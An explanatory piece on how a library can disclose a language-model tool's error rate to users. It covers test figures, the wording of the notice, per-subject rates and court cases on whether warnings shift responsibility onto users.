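> A language model wrote this answer, and no librarian has checked it. In our November 2026 test, about one answer in five was wrong. Some gave wrong facts, such as the year the town hall opened. Others reached wrong conclusions, such as a wrong return date worked out from the correct loan period. Check names, dates and totals on the linked page. If there is no link, ask the reference desk, which also corrects errors. *How we tested this tool*

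The last line links to the details:

- **Model:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it, installed on 5 October 2026.
- **Test:** 400 questions from library users. Two librarians graded each response against the catalogue and reference books.
- **Results:** 300 correct answers, 72 wrong answers and 28 replies of "I don't know". The tool was wrong on 18 per cent of questions (range 14 to 22) and in 19.4 per cent of the answers it gave.
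- **Errors:** 50 factual and 22 in reasoning.
- **Sources:** the catalogue and our web pages for books and services. For local history, the model's training text, which ends in December 2023.
- **Corrections:** the reference librarian replies within two working days and keeps a public list of corrected answers.

The short notice gives the rate per answer because anyone who sees it already has an answer. It rounds 19.4 per cent to "one in five" because 400 questions are too few to justify a decimal. Journalists, schools and other libraries that want to compare tools can still see the full figures.

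"No librarian has checked it" replaces a vaguer statement that the content is AI-generated. Users of a library's website might otherwise assume that the staff vouch for the answer, much as Moffatt relied on the airline's site. The two examples show that an answer can contain correct facts and still be wrong, so a reader who checks only the loan period would miss the error.

The better notice replaces "important information" with names, dates and totals, which readers can spot on the screen. It also gives a fallback for answers without a link, because these come from stored knowledge and are the hardest to check. It directs questions and corrections to the same desk, so a user who finds an error doesn't have to look for another address.

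This notice is much longer than the usual warning, and no experiment has tested one like it. The library could find out whether it works by showing it to half of a group of volunteers and the usual warning to the other half. Both halves would also see some answers that the librarians know to be right and others they know to be wrong. The better notice should make people accept fewer of the wrong answers without making them reject many of the right ones.

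### Why one rate can mislead

A single rate can hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose the library's results split as follows:

| Subject | Questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue and services | 250 | 229 | 15 | 6 | 6.1% |
| Local history | 150 | 71 | 57 | 22 | 44.5% |
| All | 400 | 300 | 72 | 28 | 19.4% |

The figure "about one answer in five" is then wrong for everyone, because it makes answers about the catalogue look three times as unreliable as they are and badly understates the risk for someone researching a local family. The overall rate also depends on what people ask. If a school project raised local history from 38 to 80 per cent of the questions, the share answered wrongly would rise from 18 to about 32 per cent with no change to the model.

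The library should therefore show an error rate of "nearly half" beside answers about local history and "about one in sixteen" beside the others. Giving separate rates also limits the damage that warnings do to trust in correct answers. On rough estimates from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedging every answer helps users only if the tool's accuracy is below a threshold, which lies between 57 and 74 per cent depending on the wording. The library's tool is right 81 per cent of the time overall, but only 55 per cent of the time on local history. A strong warning therefore probably belongs on local history answers but not on answers about the catalogue.

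An operator can divide its results only so finely. The rate for local history already has a range of about 36 to 53 per cent. If the library reported a separate rate for ten questions about the old railway and found two errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. For groups this small, describing the errors is better than publishing a percentage.

In an error rate, a wrong shelf number and a false accusation against a named person also count equally. The operator can report serious errors separately, but it has to define "serious" before grading begins and publish the definition. Otherwise it risks the kind of dispute Pieces had with Texas.

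### Whether disclosure shifts responsibility to users

Walters argued that a warning lets a company publish falsehoods and leave others to deal with them. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who repeats a story after admitting that it may not be true. The court nevertheless gave OpenAI's warnings considerable weight. Goldman observes in his post that there is little point in bringing such claims if warnings are enough to defeat them.

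The objection is strongest against a general warning, which requires no work from the operator and stays true however bad the tool becomes. It is weaker against a dated error rate, because outsiders can test the figure and the operator has to answer for it if it is false. A named contact also requires work from the operator. Neither the Canadian tribunal nor the European task force accepted that a company could leave accuracy to its users.

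Publishing an error rate carries a risk that a vague warning avoids. Texas investigated Pieces over a specific figure, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer to publish none. Article 13 will remove that option for high-risk systems in the EU, but developers of most tools will still have it. Customers can still ask for test results before choosing a tool and treat a refusal as a reason to choose another.

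Disclosure also doesn't make a tool fit for use. If nearly half of its answers about local history are wrong, the library shouldn't rely on a notice to protect its users. The library could add the town's archives to the documents the tool searches, or pass those questions to a librarian, and then run the test again.
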